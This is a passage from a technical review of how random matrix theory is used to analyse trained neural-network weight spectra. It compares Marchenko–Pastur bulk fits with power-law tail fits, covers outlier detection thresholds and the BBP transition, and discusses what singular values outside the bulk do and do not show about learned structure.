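known as the Wigner surmise. Thamm and colleagues tested 22 trained layers from networks with 512 or 1,024 units per layer, MiniAlexNet, AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19. No layer departed from this density at the 5% significance level, and the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.99. They also counted singular values in windows of increasing length. The variance of the count grew only logarithmically with the length, as it does for random matrices, whereas independent points would have produced linear growth.

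Thamm and colleagues compared the entries of the singular vectors with a Gaussian distribution, as expected for a random matrix. Most vectors were consistent with it, but those belonging to the largest singular values were not, so they concluded that the learned information is in these vectors. The abstract of *Random matrix theory analysis of neural network weight matrices* gives the same interpretation for feedforward and convolutional networks trained on image recognition.

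A spectrum can pass the gap test without fitting the Marchenko–Pastur curve, so the test's clean results are weaker evidence than they seem. AlexNet's three fully connected layers passed with p-values of 0.67, 0.23 and 0.16, but Martin and Mahoney found no satisfactory fit for these same layers. The vector test can miss a learned direction that is spread evenly over many neurons, because its entries can look Gaussian.

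Thamm and colleagues also trained networks in the lazy regime by multiplying the outputs by five before the final step, so that tiny changes in the weights had large effects. The spectrum of the second hidden layer hardly changed during training, yet the network reached 50.4% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.2% for an ordinary network. Restoring that layer's initial weights lowered accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something that was not visible in its spectrum. When they subtracted the initial weights and analysed only the change, the vectors with the largest singular values stood out as non-random. This check requires the initial weights, but it is more sensitive than analysing the trained matrix.

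A later experiment by the same group, in *Small Singular Values Matter*, is evidence against treating the random parts of a weight matrix as irrelevant. The group trained one CIFAR-10 network normally, which reached 53.5% accuracy, and another with its first two weight matrices frozen at their random starting values, which reached 46%. In both networks, they then set singular values in the first two matrices to zero until 80% of the sum of the singular values was gone. The normally trained network still scored 50%, but the frozen one dropped to chance because its later layers had learned to work with those particular random matrices.

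### Same exponents, opposite verdicts

Researchers disagree most sharply about the tail of the spectrum. Thamm and colleagues fitted power laws to the same AlexNet and VGG19 layers as Martin and Mahoney and obtained identical exponents, but the two groups then asked different questions about those exponents.

| Layer | α in both studies | Martin and Mahoney's best fit | Thamm and colleagues' p-value | Their verdict on the power law |
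|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, first | 2.29 | Power law | 0.0004 | Rejected |
| AlexNet, second | 2.25 | Power law | 0.0004 | Rejected |
| AlexNet, third | 3.02 | Power law | 0.999 | Not rejected |
| VGG19, first | 2.27 | Power law | 0.0011 | Rejected |
| VGG19, second | 2.19 | Power law | 0.0007 | Rejected |
| VGG19, third | 2.07 | Truncated power law | 0.059 | Rejected, truncated version fits better |

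Martin and Mahoney compared several candidate curves to find the closest fit. Thamm and colleagues tested whether the power law fit closely enough. They simulated 2,500 datasets from each fitted power law, refitted a power law to each dataset, and counted how many datasets deviated from their own fitted curve at least as much as the real spectrum deviated from its curve. A p-value of 0.0004 means that one of the 2,500 did. Across eight layers, including those from two smaller networks, they rejected the power law in six.

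The rejections of an exact power law are solid. If anything, the test favours the power law, because the simulated values are independent, whereas the singular values of a single matrix repel each other and should lie closer to their true curve. But the rejections don't establish that the spectrum is a band plus a few outliers. A random matrix with heavy-tailed entries doesn't have an exact power-law spectrum at finite size either, and Martin and Mahoney count a truncated power law as support for their view. Thamm and colleagues also describe the tails as heavy, though without a single exponent. Their results largely undermine the claim that α is a real property of a layer, but they don't show that AlexNet's spectrum has a band edge.

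Later work often applies both descriptions to one matrix. *Diffract* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to new subject areas, separates outliers with a rescaled Marchenko–Pastur edge and also fits a power-law exponent. It checks the power-law fit by the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. That gap measures how close the fit is, but it doesn't show whether the power law is acceptable without a comparison like the 2,500 simulations.

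Widening a network tests whether its weight spectrum is noise plus a fixed number of learned directions or follows a power law. In the first case, the number of outliers stays the same as the matrix grows, so their share of the spectrum halves when both sides double. Under a power law, the share of singular values beyond any fixed point stays constant, and the largest squared singular value grows as m^(1/(α−1)) relative to the rest of the spectrum. With α = 2.25, doubling both sides would multiply it by about 1.7. In a similar test by Lauditi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 networks fit the first case but ImageNet and language models did not, so the answer may depend on the task as well as the size.

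Checking the histogram's shape near the supposed edge is a quicker test. The density of a Marchenko–Pastur bulk falls to zero there as a square root, so the curve is concave. In AlexNet's first layer, the curve is convex and continues into the tail. Fitting σ to the middle of the spectrum before looking at the edge would make this comparison less subjective.

### Theories of the heavy tail

Many large trained networks have heavy-tailed spectra without heavy-tailed entries, though the correlation traps of Prakash and Martin are an exception. In *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) looked for a mechanism that would produce such spectra.

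They also doubt that the data alone are responsible, since different architectures trained on the same data should then have similar exponents. Among the ImageNet classifiers in Martin and Mahoney's survey, α ranged from 1.95 to 5.26. Hu and colleagues showed that part of that range comes from the shapes of the matrices, so it is weaker evidence against the data explanation than it appears.

Hodgkinson and colleagues start instead from the repulsion between eigenvalues. In an ordinary real random matrix, the joint probability density of the eigenvalues contains a factor |xᵢ − xⱼ| for every pair, which makes close pairs unlikely. They raise each factor to the power κ/N, where N is the number of eigenvalues and κ is a new parameter. As κ goes to infinity, the spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a fixed κ, the spectrum has no upper edge, and its tail gets heavier as κ falls. They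 associate a small κ with structure in the matrix. An unrestricted matrix has κ = N, a diagonal one has κ = 0, and matrices built from smaller factors lie in between.

The theory of Hodgkinson and colleagues predicts a truncated power law for weight matrices, which agrees with what Thamm and colleagues found in the third layer of VGG19. Hodgkinson and colleagues also matched their curves to MiniAlexNet layers trained with different batch sizes. The Marchenko–Pastur limit, with separate terms for the spikes, fit the early phases, and curves with κ from 5.5 down to 0.001 fit the later ones. Their theorem for weights covers only a final linear layer fitted to fixed features, so applying it to other layers is an extrapolation.

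The gap data create a problem for this mechanism. In a layer with 1,000 singular values and κ = 5.5, the exponent on each factor would be 0.0055, so neighbouring values would barely repel one another and their gaps would look like those between independent points. Thamm and colleagues estimated repulsion strengths between 0.79 and 1.04, including those for AlexNet and VGG, on a scale where 0 means no repulsion and 1 means the full random-matrix value. The model may still describe the overall shape of the tail, since Hodgkinson and colleagues treat the weakened repulsion as an approximation.

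Researchers who emphasize heavy-tailed spectra still use the Marchenko–Pastur edge as the reference for mildly trained layers. *SETOL* (2025), a theory of learning in this tradition, defines a spike as an eigenvalue that exceeds that edge by more than an allowance for Tracy–Widom fluctuations. The two camps therefore define outliers the same way, but they disagree about how many layers have a Marchenko–Pastur bulk.

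### Vision transformers and language models

More recent measurements suggest that which camp is right can differ between layers of the same network. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* reports separate fits for two projection matrices from the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with errors of 0.01 and 0.74, as discussed under noise variance.

The study uses this variation to decide how heavily to prune each layer. It models the weights as noise plus a low-rank signal, but does not present this as a description of trained transformers. The unpruned model had an accuracy of 85.11% on ImageNet. Removing half the weights and briefly retraining reduced accuracy to 81.67% when the smallest weights were removed first, and to 82.57% when the Marchenko–Pastur edge guided the cut directly. Using the fit only to set each layer's budget, and then restoring the most useful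 weights, gave 83.27%. The edge gives some information about what can be removed, but it is more useful as a rough guide to how heavily to prune each layer.

*Small Singular Values Matter* gives the broadest comparison of matrix types in language models, covering BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows where outliers appeared in the tenth block of Pythia and Llama. The projections are the feed-forward matrices that widen each block's activations and then narrow them again. The gate is an extra matrix that Llama uses to scale some of these activations up or down.

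| Matrix | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Above the band | Above |
| Key and value | Above | Above and below |
| Attention output | None | None |
| Up-projection | Above and below | Above and below |
| Gate | Not present | Above and below |
| Down-projection | Above and below | None below |

In each of the three models, query matrices deviated more from the band than attention-output matrices did, averaged over all blocks. In Pythia, block 20 had many more large singular values than block 2. Strong outliers in block 20's value matrix were clearly visible after 143,000 updates but not after 50,000.

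A matrix can learn something during training and still end with singular values close to the Marchenko–Pastur band. The study takes the attention-output matrices' closeness to the band as a sign that they learned little, but after 1,000 updates these matrices had already aligned with the activations entering the layer. The alignment later faded in block 10 but persisted for the largest singular values in block 15. The model may also need the singular values in the bulk, since Dewage and colleagues found that removing values well inside the bulk of LLaMA-3-8B's output matrices reduced accuracy.

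### Below the lower edge

Outliers below the band occur only in non-square matrices, where every singular value starts well above zero. Training can shrink one of these values, which weakens the network's response to an input direction it should ignore.

Whether a singular value counts as a lower outlier depends on σ. *Small Singular Values Matter* calculated σ from the variance of all the entries of each matrix, because strong regularisation had shrunk some of the Llama matrices and made their initial variance useless. The variance of all the entries includes the learned part, so it hides outliers above the band and can create false ones below it.

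The 1024 × 4096 noise matrix with σ = 0.02 has its lower edge at 0.64. If added outliers hold 10% of the total squared norm, the lower edge computed from that norm rises to about 0.675, and roughly ten noise singular values fall below it. If the outliers hold half the squared norm, the computed edge rises to about 0.905, and nearly a fifth of the noise singular values fall below it. Llama's key and value matrices have this shape, so an analyst counting their lower outliers should first estimate σ from the middle of the spectrum.

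Even so, some of the lower outliers are real, because their directions match the data. The study compared each input-side singular vector with the main directions of variation in the activations entering the layer and took the closest match. For the up-projection in BERT's block 10, the match exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and dropped sharply inside the band. A random direction in that 768-dimensional space would reach only about 0.12. An error in σ can't produce this pattern, because the comparison doesn't use σ.

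The small singular values also affect the models' performance. In Pythia, the study set one tenth of the singular values to zero at a time, in all matrices of one type, and measured the rise in perplexity on a collection of books. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity greatly for every matrix type. In the up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing a tenth from the middle.

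Removing the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values before fine-tuning on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, left accuracy within the spread of five training runs, but removing the same tenth after fine-tuning reduced accuracy sharply. The smallest tenth can include ordinary bulk values as well as lower outliers. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuned models depend on the bottom of the spectrum, but not how much of that dependence comes from values outside the Marchenko–Pastur band.

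## What a singular value outside the bulk shows

Researchers often go straight from an outlier to a statement about what the network learned. Olsen and colleagues took the values past the Tracy–Widom threshold in their trained networks to be "highly correlated learned features". *EigenTrack* (2025), which follows the spectra of a language model's activations in order to detect hallucinations, treats eigenvalues outside the bulk as signal and those inside it as "noise-dominated directions". Either reading may be right for a given matrix, but each one compresses a chain of separate claims:

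1. The singular value lies above the threshold.
2. So the matrix isn't independent noise of the estimated variance.
3. So it has structure.
4. So training put the structure there.
5. So the network uses it.
6. So it has a meaning that a person can name.

When a singular value is above the threshold, the Tracy–Widom test justifies concluding only that the matrix is not independent noise of the assumed variance. Each further claim can be false even when the one before it is true.

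| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The matrix has structure | Shuffled copies, including shuffles within rows and within columns | A few very large weights produce the outlier wherever they sit |
| Training put it there | The initial weights | The starting matrix already had it, for example as a non-zero mean |
| The network uses it | An intervention that changes the direction and measures the outputs | No input points along the direction |
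| A person can name it | An examination of the singular vectors | The vectors mix several features with noise |

### What the test rejects

The threshold depends on the null model's assumptions and on σ̂. A singular value above it is evidence that at least one of these is wrong, but the test doesn't identify which.

If an outlier disappears when the weights are shuffled across the whole matrix, and also when they are shuffled only within rows or only within columns, the most likely remaining explanation is a pattern that spans rows and columns together. This is roughly what people mean by structure in a weight matrix.

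### How training pushes a singular value out of the bulk

There is good theory for how training creates such a pattern. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, solved a simple case exactly. A teacher matrix uvᵀ, whose only nonzero singular value is 1, labels random inputs. A student matrix W of the same shape starts from independent Gaussian weights and learns to reproduce the labels. With unlimited data and a squared-error loss, one step of gradient descent at learning rate ε gives

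W′ = (1 − ε)W + ε·uvᵀ.

So each step shrinks the noise and strengthens the learned direction. After t steps, the noise is multiplied by (1 − ε)ᵗ, and the learned direction has strength 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ.

Whether an outlier appears depends on how the matrix responds to the input direction v. Noise alone sends v to a vector of length about σ√m, or 0.64 in the example matrix. Park and colleagues' condition for an outlier, in the notation used here, is that the full matrix sends v to a vector longer than σ√(m + √(mn)), which is 1.11. If the learned response is unrelated to the noise response, the two are nearly perpendicular and their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. The learned part must then contribute √(1.11² − 0.64²), or about 0.91, which is the detection limit σ(mn)^(1/4). Mathematicians call crossing this limit the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché (BBP) transition.

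Suppose the student is the example matrix and the learning rate is 0.01. The outlier appears after 65 steps, when the learned part has a strength of only 0.48, because the noise has by then shrunk by almost half. If the noise had kept its size, the outlier would have appeared only after 235 steps. After 300 steps the learned part has a strength of 0.95 and the edge has dropped to 0.09. The outlier is now ten times the current edge but only half the initial edge, so an analyst who still used the initial σ would miss it.

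In this model the teacher's directions are independent of the student's starting weights. In a real network the learned directions depend on those weights, which can change the detection limit a great deal. If the learned response to v points the same way as the noise response, their lengths add, and a learned strength of 1.11 − 0.64 = 0.47 is enough to produce an outlier. If it points the opposite way, it has to cancel the noise first and needs a strength of 1.11 + 0.64 = 1.75.

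In May 2026, Lauditi and colleagues published a theory that accounts for this dependence. They derived an equation whose solutions are the positions of the outliers. Its inputs are the overlaps between the vectors that make up the updates and the sensitivity of those vectors to the initial weights. The equation has no solution before training, but solutions can appear as updates accumulate, and the first one marks when an outlier leaves the bulk. They tested the theory on a network with three hidden layers, trained on a quadratic function of one direction in a ten-dimensional input. The predicted outliers closely followed the measured ones.

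The theory also shows that outliers depend on the training set-up as well as on the task. In linear networks with a small fixed number of outputs, as many outliers emerged as there were outputs, and the bulk stayed unchanged. The size of the outliers grew with a multiplier that sets how much the network's internal features change during training. When this multiplier is near zero, the network is in the lazy regime. Under μP, a common rule for scaling the weights and learning rates with width, the outliers developed almost identically at every width. Under the NTK scaling rule, they depended strongly on width.

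Training can even create outliers that have nothing to do with the task and so aren't learned structure. In the teacher–student model, a learning rate above 1 makes the weights overshoot the teacher on every step, and one above 2 makes training diverge. In this large-step regime, Park and colleagues describe spurious isolated values that don't align with the teacher's direction.

To establish that training produced an outlier, an analyst should compute the spectrum of the initial matrix and, if possible, analyse the difference between the trained and initial weights. The initial weights of a published model are often unavailable. Drawing new ones from the same initialization recipe is a partial substitute, since it shows which spectra the recipe usually gives but not what the original run started from.

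### Whether the network uses the direction

An outlier multiplies its input direction v by a large factor, but this matters only if the activations entering the layer have a component along v and later layers respond to the matching output direction u. The spectrum of one matrix doesn't show whether either condition holds.

The direct test is to change the outlier and measure the effect on the outputs. Setting it to zero is crude because it also removes the noise along that direction. Lowering it to the bulk edge removes the excess and leaves a value that noise could have produced. The test also needs a control of similar size. In the example matrix, an outlier at 2.14 has about as much squared norm as three typical bulk values, so the analyst can delete three random bulk values and compare the effects. The ablation of Mistral-7B's attention matrices lacked such a control. Some outliers turn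 out to matter little, such as the "benign" correlation traps of Prakash and Martin.

The Hessian also indicates which directions in the weights matter, and using it takes less computation than an intervention. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Haink, 2023), a master's thesis, reports that the singular value decomposition is a practical way to find the directions that matter most in the Hessian. This suggests that directions with large singular values are often important. But the Hessian can't replace an intervention, because it describes only small changes to the weights and removing an outlier is a large change.

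### Whether a person can name it

Analysts usually interpret an outlier by looking at its singular vectors, for instance by finding the inputs with the largest component along v. If the outlier is near the edge of the bulk, those vectors are mostly noise. In the example matrix, a learned direction of strength 1.1 produces an outlier at 1.95, and only 23% of the squared length of the outlier's input singular vector lies along the learned direction.

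Strong outliers can also mislead, because singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other and learned features need not be. Suppose training has added two features of strength 1.2 with perpendicular output directions, and the cosine between their input directions is 0.6. The singular value decomposition of the learned part returns their sum, with a strength of 1.52, and their difference, with a strength of 0.76, instead of the two original features. Only the sum is strong enough to produce an outlier, so the analyst would find one outlier whose input vector is a blend of the two features.

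A related problem arises when several learned directions have the same strength. In *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) proved how closely an outlier's singular vectors align with the learned directions. For directions of equal strength, the theorem gives only the alignment with the space they span together. The noise can rotate the vectors freely within that space, so the individual vectors may not be meaningful even though the space is.

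An analyst who thinks a vector has a particular meaning can test this idea by predicting which new inputs will have a large component along it. Because the prediction can fail, this is a better test than finding a plausible label for the top ten examples, which is nearly always possible.

### Learned directions that leave no outlier

Concluding that a singular value inside the bulk is noise is even less safe. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi proved that if a learned direction is random relative to the noise and at or below the detection limit, the largest singular value converges to the bulk edge as the matrix grows. For a single learned direction, the top singular vectors also lose all alignment with it. In the example matrix, the detection limit is about 0.91 and the bulk edge is 1.92, so a direction that stretches its input by 0.8 does not produce a singular value outside the bulk.

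The limit exists because the Marchenko–Pastur density falls to zero at the edge. The same theorem gives a limit of zero for a spectrum that ends abruptly. This is consistent with the earlier finding that any learned direction stands out from an orthogonal matrix.

A direction can be strong enough for the network to use even if it does not stand out in the spectrum. For the direction of strength 0.8, an input of length 1 along v gives an output of 0.8 along u. The noise adds only about 0.02 to that output, so a later layer that responds to u receives a clear signal. The singular value decomposition misses this direction because it searches all pairs of directions for the largest stretch, and some pair in the noise always gives a stretch of about 1.92.

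An analyst who already has a candidate for v, perhaps from the activations, can measure the length of Wv instead of searching for v. Noise alone gives a length of 0.64, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. The learned direction raises the length to 1.02, 27 standard deviations higher. The detection limit therefore applies to an analyst who has only the spectrum.

It also depends on the matrix the analyst chooses. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* computes the same limit for windows of recent parameter updates, and in its experiments the singular values of those windows were at least 20 times the limit.

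#### Many weak directions

The theorem applies when the number of learned directions stays fixed as the matrix grows. Landau, Mel and Ganguli (2023), in *Singular vectors of sums of rectangular random matrices*, found that in simulated matrices with 1,000 rows, ten equal signals were enough to move the largest singular value and the alignment of its singular vectors with the signals substantially away from the theorem's predictions.

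They then developed a theory for signals whose number grows in proportion to the matrix. As such signals get stronger, the spectrum changes from one hump to two connected humps, and then to a bulk with separate outliers. The singular vectors already align partly with the signals while the spectrum is still a single hump. A matrix with a smooth spectrum and no outliers can therefore have singular vectors that carry learned information, and the detection limit for a few directions no longer marks the signal strength at which they start to carry it.

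Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, extend the calculation to signals whose strengths follow a power law, and say it is useful in late-stage neural-network training. This may eventually help with the heavy-tailed layers, where counting outliers makes little sense.

A single gradient step can produce almost all of the bulk's width without creating any outliers. Lauditi and colleagues analysed this step in a linear network with many outputs. When the layer is much wider than its input, its initial singular values are nearly equal, so the bulk starts with almost no width. The update spreads them into a smooth band with the shape of a shifted Marchenko–Pastur law. With four times as many outputs as inputs and an update of strength 1, the squared singular values (divided by the width) go from about 1 to a band between 1.25 and 3.25.

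Experiments that delete bulk singular values give mixed results. The normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier from Thamm's group lost little accuracy, but LLaMA models lost much of their accuracy on exam questions.

### When the null model is already known to be false

We already know that a trained matrix isn't pure noise, because gradient descent has added a structured update at every step. We therefore seem to learn very little from rejecting the null model. Statisticians raise the same objection to tests of "no effect" when some effect is certain to exist. With enough data, such a test detects every effect, however trivial, and its result mostly reflects the sample size.

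An outlier's p-value and its distance above the edge in Tracy–Widom units are poor measures of its importance. In a matrix of 4.2 million weights, a learned direction that is only moderately strong can produce an outlier dozens of units above the edge, and that number grows with the size of the matrix.

The comparison with ordinary significance tests is less apt below the edge, because a larger matrix doesn't lower the detection limit the way more data lets those tests detect smaller effects. If the layer grows with the same aspect ratio and its initial weights shrink to keep σ√n constant, as the usual initialisations do, the limit stays at about 0.91 and the edge at 1.92. An outlier therefore implies that the matrix isn't just noise and, if the learned direction is unrelated to the noise, that its strength is above the detection limit.

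Above the edge, the distance from it can be converted into an estimate of strength. An outlier's singular value always overstates the learned part, because the noise adds to it. *Near-optimal matrix recovery from random linear measurements* (2017) gives the correction that minimises the squared error when an analyst reconstructs the learned part. In the notation used here it replaces s by

√((s² − (m + n)σ²)² − 4mnσ⁴) / s

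for values above the edge, and by zero for values below it. The table applies it to four planted directions in the example matrix. The two "learned share" columns give the part of each singular vector's squared length that belongs to the planted direction.

| Planted strength | Singular value | Tracy–Widom units above the edge | Learned share, output vector | Learned share, input vector | Corrected value |
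|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.93 | 2 | 23% | 12% | 0.17 |
| 1.1 | 1.95 | 9 | 40% | 23% | 0.34 |
| 1.5 | 2.14 | 62 | 73% | 50% | 0.91 |
| 4.0 | 4.25 | 650 | 97% | 90% | 3.75 |

The corrected value is lower than the planted strength because it allows for the tilt of the singular vectors. If the observed vectors are mostly noise, putting the full strength along them would add more error than signal. The second row is as certain as the fourth by the usual standards of significance, but its best reconstruction keeps a value of only 0.34, compared with 3.75 for the fourth. The objection is that analysts should report this difference, and they need the edge to calculate it.

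The estimate depends on the accuracy of σ̂. If σ̂ is 1% too low, the corrected value in the first row rises from 0.17 to 0.31, while the one in the last row changes by less than 0.5%. Values just above the edge are therefore a poor basis for any claim about size.

Martin and Mahoney trained a 512 × 512 layer whose squared singular values have a bulk edge at 3.2 and a maximum of 7.2. For this layer, the same theory gives a learned strength of about 2.3 and puts about 85% of the squared length of each corresponding singular vector in the learned direction. That is enough to make the vectors worth examining, but the figures assume that the learned part is unrelated to the initial noise, which is generally not true in a trained network.
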